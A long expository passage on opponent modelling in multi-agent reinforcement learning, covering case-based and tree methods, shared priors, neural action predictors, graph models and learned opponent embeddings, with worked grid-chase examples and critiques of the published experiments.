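Some methods adjust the similarity measure to the opponent. Albrecht and Stone describe one by Timo Steffens, in which the distance between two cases is a weighted sum of the differences in their attributes. The method sets the weights using the opponent's goal and a network that links each sub-goal to the attributes that matter for it. In soccer, the positions of the defending team's players matter a lot to a forward who wants to shoot, while those of the forward's own defenders hardly matter.

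In the example of the runner with ten energy levels, if energy counts as much as position, a stored case from the same cells with a different energy level may look as distant as one from across the grid. A weight of zero on energy makes the ten copies of each position pair identical. If tiring changes how the runner acts, though, a zero weight merges states in which it acts differently. Weights that depend on the opponent's goal will also be poor if the guess about that goal is poor.

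Other methods search for the right conditions automatically. *Non-Stationary Policy Learning in 2-Player Zero Sum Games* (Jensen, Boley and colleagues, 2005) tests one such method in repeated matrix games such as rock-paper-scissors. According to Albrecht and Stone, the method counts the opponent's actions separately for every possible subset of the most recent events, discards subsets whose predictions are too uncertain, and uses the most certain of the rest. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits if the opponent always does the same thing, 1 bit for an even choice between two actions and about 1.6 bits for an even choice among three.

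An opponent might always play the move that would have beaten the modelling agent's previous move. A table that conditions on both players' last two moves has 81 rows, most of them empty early in the match. A table that conditions only on the modelling agent's last move has three rows, and after a few rounds each row contains counts for only one reply, so its entropy is 0. The agent can then predict the opponent's reply to a combination of four moves that has never occurred.

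But the search can find patterns that are only chance. With four recent moves, there are 15 subsets to consult before every prediction, and many of their rows contain only a couple of observations. If the opponent plays at random, about a third of the rows with two observations will contain the same move twice. These rows have an entropy of 0, so a method that picks the lowest entropy will pick them unless it corrects for small samples.

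Chakraborty and Stone's 2014 method, which Albrecht and Stone also describe, counts the opponent's actions after the last n observations, the last n − 1, and so on, then uses the shortest history whose predictions are close to those of the longest. When a long sequence is new, its most recent part has usually been seen before, and if the opponent has a short memory, ignoring the earlier part doesn't make predictions worse. The method is less efficient against an opponent that repeats its own move from three rounds earlier, because it has to keep all three rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, three rounds of both players' moves have 729 possible values, while a search over subsets of those moves could isolate the one relevant move, which has three.

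A designer can also replace the history with a few summaries of it. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) does this for the Lemonade Stand Game, in which three sellers repeatedly choose places on a circular beach. The agent measures how far each opponent's choices are from that opponent's previous places and from the best replies to another player's previous places, giving more weight to recent rounds. It then classes each opponent as staying put, following a particular player, or neither. These classes and the agent's own last choice of whether to stay or follow give 48 states, few enough to learn from a small number of rounds.

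Munoz de Cote and colleagues compared the resulting program with the entries of the game's first tournament, and it did better than the winner. Its classes suit a game in which two sellers can gain by settling into a pattern at the third one's expense. The program puts an opponent with some other habit, such as moving two places clockwise every round, in the "neither" class, along with every other opponent that the designers did not anticipate.

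### Decision trees

A decision-tree algorithm derives the classes of states from the data. It splits the observations using the yes/no question about the state that leaves the least uncertainty about the opponent's action, then repeats this within each branch until the branch contains only one action or too few observations to split. For a new state, the tree predicts the action frequencies in the final branch reached by the answers for that state.

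Before any split, the entropy of the runner's actions over all 10,000 states is 2.0 bits. Splitting on whether the chaser is to the left reduces it to 1.3 bits on average, while splitting on whether the chaser is below reduces it only to 1.8. The tree therefore splits on left and right first, and further splits on the walls would separate the remaining cases. Irrelevant variables do little harm if there are enough data. For example, splitting on the runner's energy barely reduces the entropy, so the tree does not use it.

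Most decision trees split on one variable at a time, so the form of the input still matters. A tree that receives only the two agents' columns cannot test in a single split whether one is smaller than the other. It has to approximate that comparison with several splits, such as "is the runner's column above 4?", and each split needs its own observations. If the designer supplies the difference between the columns, the tree can make the comparison in one split.

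A tree also makes a prediction for every state, however far that state is from the data. In the earlier example of 40 moves, the chaser was always on the left and the runner always stepped right. Because every move was the same, the tree makes no splits and predicts "right" with certainty in all 10,000 states, including those with the chaser on the right. The case-based method with a small radius would return its default in those states.

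According to Albrecht and Stone, Barrett and colleagues used decision trees to model other agents in 2013. Ledezma and colleagues had used them for robot soccer in 2009. A soccer robot can observe where the other players are but not which commands they gave, so one classifier estimates a player's last action from two consecutive states, and another predicts the next action from the current state and that estimate. If the first classifier is wrong, the second receives a wrong input.

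Uther and Veloso used generalisation to learn values in their hexagonal soccer game, including a method that extends an earlier tree learner to continuous states. Their generalising learners needed fewer games than the tabular ones but took much longer per update, so they played 1,000 games in the tests, compared with 100,000 for the tabular learners. That trade-off suits an agent facing a person or a real robot, where games are scarcer than computing time.

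### Pulling rare states towards a shared average

Trees and classes treat all their states as identical. A hierarchical prior treats them as related, so that a state with no observations takes the average of its group and a state with many keeps its own frequencies. The prediction is

p̂(a | s) = (C(s, a) + k m(a)) / (N(s) + k),

where C(s, a) is the count of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, m(a) is the average frequency of a over the whole group, and k sets how many visits the average is worth. This is Ganzfried and Sandholm's formula with the group average in place of equilibrium play, so the default now moves with every observation in the group.

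When the chaser is to the left and below, the class average is 80% right, 16% up and 4% stay, and the model predicts these averages in any unvisited state of the class. If the runner is against the wall in one of these states and steps up on every visit, the predicted probability of "up" with k = 5 is 30% after one visit, passes that of "right" after the fourth, and reaches 83% after 20. The error from merging states gradually disappears as a state is revisited, but remains in new states.

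The agent can also estimate k from the data. A large k is right if the states in a group differ no more than chance would produce, and a small k is right if the runner has a firm habit in each state that differs between states. After 1,000 observations, the chaser has seen about 47 positions more than once, and the runner always repeated its action in them. A runner that chose at random with the class frequencies would have done so only about two thirds of the time, which is evidence for a small k. With k = 0.5, a single visit raises the estimated probability of "up" to 72%.

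Averaging action counts over a group of states is useful only if each action means the same thing throughout the group. Over the whole grid, the runner steps left 36% of the time and right 36% of the time, so an average over all states barely helps predict its next move. If the designer relabels the actions relative to the chaser, such as "horizontally away" and "vertically away", the runner steps horizontally away 72% of the time in the same data, and this pattern carries over to states it has not visited.

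This method fails against opponents that behave unusually in states where they are rarely seen. Three of the opponents in Li and Huang's tests each made a single rare blunder. A shared average would predict good play at that point, and the few observations of the blunder would have little weight against the prior.

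## Neural networks that predict an opponent's next action

The softmax model in the last section could use only features that a designer had thought of. A neural network learns its own features from the raw description of the state. It passes that description through one or more layers of units. Each unit takes a sum of its inputs, weighted by adjustable weights, and applies a simple function to the total. The outputs of the last hidden layer replace the chosen features f(s), and a softmax turns them into a probability for each of the opponent's actions.

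The most common function, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose the network receives only the coordinates of the chaser and the runner, four numbers from 1 to 10. A unit that computes max(0, runner's column − chaser's column) is positive only when the chaser is to the runner's left, and one that computes max(0, runner's column − 9) is positive only when the runner is against the right-hand wall. With three units of this kind for each of the four directions, a network can rank the runner's actual move first in all 10,000 states. It needs 125 adjustable numbers, while the count table needs 50,000 counters. The network can learn which comparisons matter, but training is not guaranteed to find these ones, especially from only 40 moves.

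### Fitting the network to observed actions

The training data are pairs of a state and the action the opponent took there. The cross-entropy loss for each pair is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that action. The loss is 0.11 if the network gave the action a probability of 90%, 1.61 for 20% and 4.61 for 1%, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Each training step takes a small batch of pairs and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss.

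As Albrecht and colleagues point out, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed actions, which the count table also does. An unvisited state still contributes nothing to the sum, but the network's prediction for it depends on weights trained on the visited states, whereas the table's prediction depends on entries that no observation has updated.

The shared-update equation from the last section still holds for the network's final layer, with learned features in place of chosen ones. Training also changes the earlier layers, so which states have similar features changes too. After enough varied play, two positions with the chaser on the left may produce nearly the same features even if they are far apart on the grid.

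### Deep joint-action learning

Albrecht and colleagues use such networks to extend joint-action learning to games too large for tables. Each agent has one network for the joint-action values and a separate opponent model for each of the other agents. All of these networks take the agent's own observation history as input, because in many games an agent can't see the full state. But the opponent acts on its own observations, so if it can see something that the modelling agent can't, even a perfect network can only predict the opponent's average behaviour across the situations that fit the modelling agent's history.

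At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It chooses its action as in the tabular method, from the joint-action values averaged over the opponents' predicted actions.
2. It stores its observations, everyone's actions and its reward in a replay buffer, which holds recent experience.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and adjusts the opponent models to lower their cross-entropy loss on the recorded actions.
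4. It uses the same batch to move the joint-action values towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To keep these targets steady, it computes them with an older copy of the value network, which it refreshes only at intervals.

The average in step 1 has one term for every combination of the opponents' actions, which becomes too many when there are several opponents. The agent can instead draw K combinations from its opponent models and take the plain average of their values:

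AV(h, a) ≈ (1/K) Σ Q(h, a, b_k), where h is the agent's history and b_1 to b_K are the sampled combinations.

Sampling adds noise, which can lead an agent to choose the worse move. In Uther and Veloso's payoff example, move 1 is worth 332.5 and move 2 is worth 270, but an agent that compared them on the same ten samples would choose move 2 about one time in five.

Albrecht and colleagues compared independent deep Q-learning, which ignores the other agent's actions, with a method that uses joint-action values and opponent models. They tested both on a 5 by 5 foraging grid with two agents and two items, neither of which an agent can collect alone. The game draws new positions and skill levels for every episode. There are about 300,000 ways to place two agents and two items on 25 cells, even before counting the levels, so a count table would have filled slowly. Over two million time steps and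 five training runs, the agents with joint-action values and opponent models learned to collect items reliably, and the independent learners did not. Because the independent learners lacked both joint-action values and opponent models, the test does not show how much the predictions alone contributed.

The version that sampled K = 10 actions learned faster and more reliably than the one that computed the exact average. Saving computation can't explain this, because the exact average over a single opponent's six possible actions has only six terms. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that sampling favours the opponent's most common actions, whose values the network has had more training in estimating, and that the extra noise may also help the agents explore.

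The first suggestion needs qualification because the exact average also gives rare actions little weight. An action with a probability of 2% is missing from about 82% of sets of ten samples. In the rest, it makes up at least a tenth of the average, or five times its probability. Sampling therefore usually leaves out the action's poorly estimated value and occasionally gives it too much weight, but its average weight stays the same. The textbook does not directly test either explanation.

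### Opponent information inside the value network

An agent can also use information about its opponent without computing a weighted average over the opponent's actions. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduces DRON, which adds a second network to a deep Q-network (DQN). The DQN estimates the value of each of the agent's own actions, and the second network takes features of the opponent's past behaviour as input. In the simpler design, DRON joins the second network's output to the state representation, and later layers combine the two.

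The other design is a mixture of experts. Several expert networks each estimate the values of the agent's actions, and the opponent network sets the weights w_i with which DRON adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ w_i Q_i(s, a).

This has the same form as the average in joint-action learning, with experts in place of the opponent's actions. But the experts need not correspond to actions. One may learn to specialise in aggressive opponents and another in defensive ones, without labels for the opponents.

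He and colleagues tested DRON in soccer on a 6 by 9 grid. A rule-based opponent chose an offensive or a defensive mode at random for each game. The features describing the opponent included how often it had approached the agent, avoided it, headed for either goal or stood still. These are counts too, but DRON pools them over all states, so they describe the opponent's style and are available in unvisited states. The table gives average rewards, with the average of the two modes added in the last column.

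| Network | Against the offensive mode | Against the defensive mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained only against the offensive mode | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| DQN trained only against the defensive mode | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.12 |
| DQN trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.65 |
| DRON, simple design | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.68 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.68 |

Both versions of DRON earned more on average than the DQN trained against the same mixture of opponents. Both did slightly worse against the defensive mode, so the whole gain came against the offensive mode. He and colleagues attribute the gain to DRON adapting to the opponent. But the DQN trained only against the offensive mode did just as well on average, with no information about its opponent's style. A single fixed policy was therefore good enough for both modes in this game, and DRON's gain may reflect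 better training as much as recognition of the opponent.

He and colleagues also trained DRON on the extra task of predicting the opponent's action. This slightly raised the average reward of the simple design, from 0.660 to 0.672, and slightly lowered that of the mixture of experts, from 0.675 to 0.664.

*A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) builds its system, DPIQN, around action prediction. DPIQN receives images of a soccer grid. One branch learns to predict the opponent's next action with a cross-entropy loss. Its last hidden layer, a vector of "policy features", multiplies the features that the other branch uses to estimate values. The overall loss gives the values little weight while the action predictions are still poor, so the network learns to predict the opponent's actions first.

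Against an opponent that chose its mode at random, DPIQN earned 0.999 out of a possible 1, while an ordinary DQN earned −0.063. When the opponent also switched modes every 4 to 10 steps, which it had never done in training, DPIQN earned 0.909 and a version with a memory for past observations earned 0.947. Both modes had appeared in training, so only the opponent's timing was new.

In DPIQN's ablation, a copy of the network trained without the loss on the opponent's actions reached the same final training reward, about 0.8, but took longer. Action prediction therefore sped up learning, but most of the gap in final performance between DPIQN and the DQN seems to come from other differences between the networks.

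In two-against-two games, DPIQN did best when it predicted all the other agents (0.761) and worst when it predicted only its teammate (0.233). With memory, predicting only the teammate was best (0.854). The paper concludes that modelling some of the agents can be enough, but because the ranking changed so much with memory, it is hard to tell which ones to model.

### Agents and objects as a graph

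DPIQN and DRON take fixed-form inputs. If a network receives a list of coordinates in which the first pair always belongs to the first runner, the weights it learns for that pair do not apply to the second runner, and the list has no place for a third runner. Graph networks remove this restriction.

Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, represent a state as a graph. Every agent and object is a vertex with attributes such as its position, its type and its last action. Edges run from every object to every agent and between the agents. A relational forward model then computes its predictions in steps:

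1. For each edge, a small network computes a message from the attributes of the two vertices it connects.
2. Each agent's vertex adds up the messages that arrive, and a second network combines the sum with the vertex's own attributes.
3. A third network updates a summary of the whole graph.
4. After several rounds, including one with a memory of earlier time steps, the model returns a probability for each action of each agent.

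The graph model uses one message network for all edges and one update network for all vertices, so what it learns about one apple applies to every apple, in whatever order the input lists them. Adding a second runner to the chase multiplies the number of states by 100 but requires no new weights.

A count table could not replace the network in the Coin Game, one of the three games Tacchetti and colleagues used. Two agents collect 12 coins in three colours on an 8 by 8 grid, and each episode places the coins at random in one of more than 10¹⁷ possible arrangements. The training set had 500,000 episodes, so a count table would almost certainly have no useful record for any of the 2,500 test episodes.

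They measured how many steps passed before the model got any agent's action wrong. This is a demanding measure. In a long game, a model that predicts every agent's action correctly 90% of the time averages 9 correct steps before its first mistake, and one that does so 80% of the time averages only 4. In the simplest game, where two agents had to cover two tiles, all the models scored about the same. In the other two games, the relational model beat an earlier graph method that had to infer which entities were connected. The models without connections between entities did worst throughout.

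The relational models also sped up learning when Tacchetti and colleagues built them into agents. Each agent's policy network received the predicted positions of the other agents as extra layers in its input image. Each learner played with partners that had already finished training. In Stag Hunt, where players can collect apples alone or catch stags together, learners with a relational model reached a score of 25 after about 600,000 steps, compared with about a million for ordinary learners. In the four-player version, they took about half as many steps as ordinary learners. All three games were fully visible, so the policy could have worked out the information in the predictions for itself. In a later re-test, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models* (Höpner, 2020), the agent with a model again needed less experience in one game, but the agent without one reached the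 same reward up to ten hours sooner.

A graph can help predictions generalise to new layouts, but does not ensure it. The attributes in these experiments included absolute positions, so moving every entity two cells to the right changes all the inputs although nothing important has changed. The model has to learn from varied examples to ignore such shifts. Describing each edge by the offset between its two entities would build in that invariance. Summing messages can also cause errors, because a vertex that receives messages from 30 apples may get a total far larger than any in training with 12. Tacchetti and colleagues randomised positions within each game but kept the rules and the kinds of object the same, so their results cover new arrangements of a familiar game.

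### Tests on new layouts

Few researchers test predictors on maps absent from training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers on cooperating with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. Nearly all vary the partner but keep the kitchen the same.

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained a pool of partners on randomly generated kitchens, keeping copies from early, middle and late in training so that the partners differed in skill. They then trained a new agent with this pool on the same range of kitchens. The agent's network also had to predict the next state from its history and its own action. The next state depends partly on where the partner moves, so the network can only predict it well by anticipating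 the partner. Unlike the cross-entropy models above, it learns this from the next state, without a separate label for the partner's action.

The agent predicted whether an AI partner would move up, down, left or right, or stay, at rates well above chance throughout an episode and across many partners and kitchens. Beating chance is a weak test, because a predictor that always names the partner's most common move can also exceed 20%. The effect on play is clearer, since the agent scored lower with unfamiliar partners when it was trained without the prediction task. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents in 100 generated kitchens that none of them had seen. Methods trained on a single kitchen failed there, including those that model a wide range of partners. Their own agent beat one trained on many kitchens without varied partners. Training on varied kitchens seems to matter more for performance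 in new kitchens than any particular network design.

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) reports a harder test. Its model, StarWM, predicts future observations in a strategy game where players see only part of the map. The paper tests the model, without retraining, on a new map and against an opponent unlike those in its training data. StarWM remained the strongest of the compared models on most measures of the economy, development and the player's own side. The main exception was a measure of the enemy's side, where a failure to predict the opponent would show up. Since the map and the opponent both changed, the test can't show which caused the weakness.

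Transformers, which relate every element of an input sequence to the others, are a natural choice for long histories. Petran and Edelkamp used one with up to 50 past observations to predict which food a rival was heading for. They had to train it on recorded games first, because when the transformer and the agent started together, the early predictions were noise, and the agent learned to ignore them and rarely recovered. DPIQN's loss deals with the same problem by putting action prediction first. Petran and Edelkamp trained separately on each of their two maps, so they did not test transfer to a new one. They also included the "unseen" rival's behaviour in the recorded games, so it was new to the agent's policy but not to the predictor. The agent's success against this rival is therefore little evidence of how well the predictor works in unfamiliar situations.

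### Confident predictions far from the data

An empty row in a count table shows that there is no data for that state, but a network returns probabilities for any input, with no indication of whether its training data included anything similar. These probabilities often become more extreme as the input moves away from the data, because the outputs of ReLU units keep growing linearly.

Suppose a network is trained only on states where the chaser is within three columns of the runner, and learns to score "right" 1 point higher than "stay" for each column between them. Considering just these two actions, it predicts "right" with a probability of 73% at one column, 95% at three and 99.99% at nine. The last figure extrapolates beyond the training data. If the runner ignores distant chasers, this near-certain prediction will be wrong.

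This affects the cautious methods used in poker. Johanson and Bowling's rule sets how much an agent trusts its model in each situation by the number of observations there, but a network does not store that number. An agent that treats a 99.99% prediction as well supported will commit to a best response in the states where it should be most careful.

*Epistemic Memory* (2025) distinguishes unreliable predictions caused by noise in the thing observed from those caused by a lack of data. If an opponent moves left half the time and right half the time, the model should predict 50% for each move, however much data it has. In an unfamiliar state, its prediction should be uncertain until data arrive. A single softmax output mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The paper names Bayesian neural networks, ensembles and calibration as the usual remedies.

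An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights. If three of five networks give "right" a probability of 95% and the other two give it 5%, their average is 59%, and the disagreement is a sign that the data do not determine the answer. But the networks can also agree on a prediction that the data do not support. If the chaser was on the left in all 40 observed moves, all five may learn to always predict "right", and give it the same high probability when the chaser is on the other side. A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. A model calibrated on old games may not be calibrated in new states.

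Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured this kind of error directly in language models, which are also transformers. The models played repeated hide-and-seek, in which a seeker tries to match a hider's choice between two options. The opponents were programs, so Xie and colleagues knew the true probability of each move and could compare it with the model's forecast. Their baseline was a constant forecast of 50%.

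In a small test on six matches, the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B had a root-mean-square error of 41 percentage points, compared with 23 for the constant forecast. After training on examples of good moves, the model played better against several opponents, but its forecast error was still 36 points, worse than the constant forecast, because its confidence added more error than its information removed.

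Training directly on the opponent's true probabilities worked much better. When Xie and colleagues also told the model the opponent's type and settings, the error fell to 10 points on 60 new matches, compared with 24 for the constant forecast. That accuracy depended on the extra information. On another set of matches, the error was 11 points with it and 23 without it, although the model had the same history of moves to learn from. Xie and colleagues then continued training one model with the description of the opponent in every example and another with it in only half. When they withheld the description, the first had an error of 22 points and the second 18. The gain was uneven, and forecasts for the simplest of the three types of learning opponent got worse.

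This is similar to the finding with new kitchens. A network predicts better in unfamiliar conditions when it has been trained on similar ones, and its confidence does not reliably indicate whether it has.

### Overwritten predictions and outdated data

Because all states share the network's weights, training on some states can make predictions worse in others. A model with two weights, b and w, can show this. Its score for "right" over "left" is b + w when the chaser is on the runner's left, and b when the chaser is on the right. With b = −2 and w = 4, the model predicts "right" with a probability of 88% in the first case and 12% in the second, which fits a runner that flees.

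Now suppose the chaser stays on the runner's right for a while, and the runner keeps stepping left. Each observation lowers b, which falls to −4 after about 50 moves with a step size of 1. The model now predicts better in this situation, giving "right" a probability of only 2%. But the lower b also reduces the score when the chaser is on the left to 0, so the probability of "right" there falls from 88% to 50%. This happens even though the runner has not changed its behaviour and the chaser has seen nothing new on that side. A count table would have kept its rows for that side unchanged.

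The usual protection against forgetting is a replay buffer. Random batches mix recent observations with older ones, so training moves the weights towards values that suit both. This protection lasts only while the older observations remain in the buffer, which in the textbook's foraging test held the latest 100,000 transitions, or 5% of the training run.

If the opponent is learning, however, old observations may be out of date, and the buffer causes the same delay as a recency window in a count table. In a buffer of 100,000 transitions, half of the relevant examples still show the old behaviour 50,000 steps after an abrupt change. A shorter buffer lets the model adapt faster but makes it more prone to forgetting, just as a short window can leave rows of a count table empty.

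Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* that any model fitted to past play lags behind an opponent that keeps improving. Their agent tries to anticipate these improvements by simulating them. It learns a model of the game, searches for the opponent's best reply to its own policy, and trains a copy of the opponent model on those replies. Repeating this produces a series of imagined opponents, each a step ahead of the last. The agent then weights them by how well each predicts the real opponent's recent actions.

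This approach replaces missing observations with an assumption about how the opponent learns, and it depends on an accurate model of the game. If the model is accurate, looking further ahead gives better estimates of the opponent's replies. In practice, the model's errors build up with every simulated step, so Yu and colleagues have to limit how far ahead the agent looks.

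## Summarising an opponent's behaviour in a learned vector

The networks in the last section can predict a known opponent's actions in unvisited states. When the opponent is new, every state is unvisited, because the modelling agent has not yet seen this opponent act. Generalising to new opponents is therefore a separate problem from generalising to new states with a known opponent.

*Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) uses "weak generalisation" for results against the opponents an agent trained with, and "strong generalisation" for results against unknown opponents. Neither term covers whether the states are new. Most of the test games place the agents at random, so even a test of weak generalisation contains many new states.

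### One network, several opponents

Suppose the chaser trains equally often against two runners, on a grid large enough to ignore the walls. The timid runner steps away from the chaser on 90% of its moves and towards it on the other 10%, and the bold runner does the reverse. A network that receives only the current state can't tell them apart. It minimises its cross-entropy loss by predicting the average of the two, 50% for each direction in every state, which is wrong for both runners. More training can't bring the average loss below 0.69, while a network that was also told which runner it faced could reach 0.33. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, make the same criticism of an ordinary deep Q-network, which in effect treats different opponents as one.

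The runner's earlier moves supply the missing information. Before the first move, the two runners are equally likely. If the runner steps away, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the timid one to 90%, and the predicted probability of another step away becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After a second step away, that prediction rises to 89%. The chaser can observe those two moves in any states, and the prediction applies in all the others. It has never seen this runner in most of them, but it has seen similar runners there in training.

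Real opponents do not come in two known types, so a neural network is usually used to compress the opponent's recent play into an embedding, a short vector that summarises its behaviour. The agent's policy takes this vector as an extra input. In principle the agent could use the opponent's policy itself as the input, but Albrecht and colleagues point out that the agent usually can't see that policy during play, and that a policy stored as a neural network has too many parameters to serve as an input.

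### Encoder and decoder

The textbook's version has two networks. The encoder takes the modelling agent's own observation history h and returns the vector m. The decoder takes only m and returns a probability for each action of every other agent at the current time step. Training adjusts both networks to lower the loss

An encoder maps h to a vector m = encoder(h). The loss is L = −Σ log p_j(a_j | m), where a_j is the action that agent j took and the sum runs over the other agents.

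This is the cross-entropy loss of the last section, except that all the information must pass through a short vector. Because the decoder doesn't receive the state, the vector must describe both the situation and the opponent. In the example, it has to record that the runner is timid and that the chaser is on its left. Papoudakis and Albrecht's decoder receives the opponent's current observation along with the vector, so the vector only needs to hold what that observation does not reveal.

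Once training ends, the agent no longer needs the decoder. Its policy and value function take the vector m as an additional input, whatever the learning algorithm. Albrecht and colleagues stop the reward signal from changing the encoder, so the encoder is trained only to predict the other agents' actions.

They tested this on an 8 by 8 version of the last section's foraging game, where each episode starts from one of about 15 million arrangements of agents and items. They compared an actor-critic algorithm (which trains a policy and a value function together) with and without the vector, over five runs. Agents with the vector learned to collect items faster, reached higher average returns and varied much less between runs.

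The test covers new states but not new opponents. Each agent had a single partner, which was learning at the same time, so the encoder never had to distinguish between opponents. The gain may come from tracking the partner's changing policy, or from the extra training task, which could have taught the agents useful features of the game.

### Modelling an opponent the agent can barely see

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the approach a harder test. Many earlier methods needed the opponent's observations and actions during play. Their method, LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), needs them only in training. The encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and its inputs are the agent's own observations and past actions. The decoder must recover both what the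 opponent saw, o_t, and what it did, a_t, from the vector z_t:

The loss is L = (1/H) Σ [(ô(z_t) − o_t)² − log p(a_t | z_t)], where ô(z_t) is the reconstructed observation and the sum runs over the H steps of an episode.

Each of the three games had ten fixed opponent policies, one of which was drawn at random for every episode. In the first game, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour and has to learn its own from its partner's messages. The second game is foraging on a 20 by 20 grid, where the agent sees four cells in each direction. In the third, the agent is prey that three predators try to surround.

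Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with agents that included an approximate upper limit, whose encoder could read the opponent's observations and actions during play, and an approximate lower limit, which had a recurrent policy but no opponent model. LIAM's returns were closer to the upper limit in all three games. The agent with no opponent model also had a memory, so it could in principle have inferred the opponent's behaviour. LIAM's advantage therefore seems to come from using the opponent's observations and actions as training targets. A version of LIAM that reconstructed only the agent's own observations and actions did worst of the six variants tested in the landmark game.

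In that game, the decoder identified both the opponent's action and the agent's own colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps. In one episode, the agent was red but had inferred by step 7 that it was blue, and it headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages, observed its partner's reactions, and turned towards the red landmark after about step 10. The encoder needs reactions like these, because if the opponent's actions don't affect what the agent observes, the vector remains an average over all the training opponents.

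A simpler alternative is to train a classifier to identify which of the ten policies the agent is facing. This performed almost as well as LIAM in the landmark game but worse in the other two, where the classifier could not tell the policies apart. When Papoudakis and colleagues combined ten ways of sending messages with ten ways of moving to make 100 opponents, the classifier did much worse than LIAM in the landmark game too. Similar vectors can represent opponents that move alike, a similarity that separate class labels don't capture.

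All these results are against the policies LIAM had trained with. The random positions make them a good test of new states, since the foraging game alone has more than 10¹⁴ possible layouts, but the results do not test LIAM against new opponents.

### Opponents that were not in training

The earlier work by Papoudakis and Albrecht did test new opponents. It used ten opponents per game, five for training and five for testing. In the two games that depend on messages, two methods that read the opponent's own observations and actions overfitted and did poorly with unknown partners. With known partners, one of these methods had earned more in every game than the method with only local information. Partners in the message games use different messages for the same colour, so recognising five codes probably helps little with a sixth.

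The method with only local information also received the agent's rewards. Removing the rewards and the end-of-episode signal made little difference against known opponents but lowered returns against unknown ones in the same two games. The agent can tell from a reward whether it has understood a message, even if the code is new.

Papoudakis and Albrecht also measured how much information each vector contained about the opponent's identity, on a scale where 1.61 means perfect identification. One of the two overfitting methods scored highest, at 1.16 to 1.41, and higher scores did not reliably go with higher returns. An agent can learn to recognise every training opponent without learning much that applies to other opponents.

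Jiang and colleagues train an encoder so that the distance between two opponents' vectors reflects how differently the opponents behave. Their method first plays a number of games against each training opponent and counts how often each combination of the two agents' actions occurs, pooled over all states. The difference between two opponents' frequencies is the target distance between their vectors. An unfamiliar opponent whose behaviour is between that of two known ones should then get a vector between theirs.

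In one test, a defender guards a target and charges at the attacker once the attacker comes within a set distance. The agent trained against defenders with distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, then played one with 0.5. It received more reward than agents whose vectors came from predicting actions, and its vector for the new defender fell in the right order among the others. This new opponent was an easy one because its distance lay within the training range. In a football test, a goalkeeper agent trained against three shooters and then faced seven others, all of them neural networks with no such ordering. It again did clearly better than the agents trained to predict actions. The shooters acted quite randomly, so their next action was hard to predict, which may explain why action prediction was a poor training task.

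Pooling the action counts over states also discards the state in which each action was taken. A runner that flees and a runner that approaches may both step left and right equally often over a whole game, so the method could give them similar vectors even though they require opposite responses.

### Predicting the agent's own rewards

Choosing to predict an opponent's next actions, observations or identity means guessing which information will be useful. MIX, a system by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, trains four separate encoders, one each to predict the opponent's action, the opponent's observation, a future state and the modelling agent's own future rewards. Another network computes a weighted sum of the four vectors, learning the weights from the agent's reward. Like LIAM, MIX needs the opponent's information only during training.

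The reward encoder learns by matching. Each training example consists of a vector and the total reward the agent earned over the next H steps, with H between 2 and 10 depending on the game. Two small networks turn the vector and the total into lists of numbers, v and u, and the loss for example t is

L = −log [exp(v_t · u_t / τ) / Σ exp(v_t · u_j / τ)], where the sum runs over all examples j in the batch and τ is fixed at 0.2.

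The contrastive loss is low when the opponent's vector matches the reward total from its own example better than the totals from other examples. With four examples and no useful information, the probability of the right match is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the dot product is 0.6 for the right match and 0.2 for each of the other three, and the temperature is 0.2, the probability rises to 71% and the loss falls to 0.34. The vector leaves out any habit of the opponent that doesn't affect the agent. However, the reward totals depend partly on the agent's own actions, so the meaning of the vector can shift as the agent's policy improves. The vector also doesn't predict the opponent's actions, so the agent cannot use it directly to weight joint-action values.

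Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX in four games, with both known and unknown opponents in three of them:

| Game | Opponents | Result for MIX |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (three cards, 33 to 50 hands per episode) | Known and new | MIX and LIAM ahead of the other methods in both cases |
| Predator-prey with limited vision | Known and new | Ahead of the rest against known opponents, ahead or level against new ones |
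| Foraging on a 9 by 9 grid | Known and new | Ahead or level, except slightly behind a method that predicts future states in one test with new opponents |
| Football against six players | Known only | Ahead of the rest |

All the methods earned less against new opponents, even though those opponents were related to the old ones. In predator-prey and foraging, the same algorithm produced both sets of opponents. In Kuhn poker, the possible opponents fall into six regions, each with a single winning reply, so an agent that has learned the six replies only has to recognise the region.

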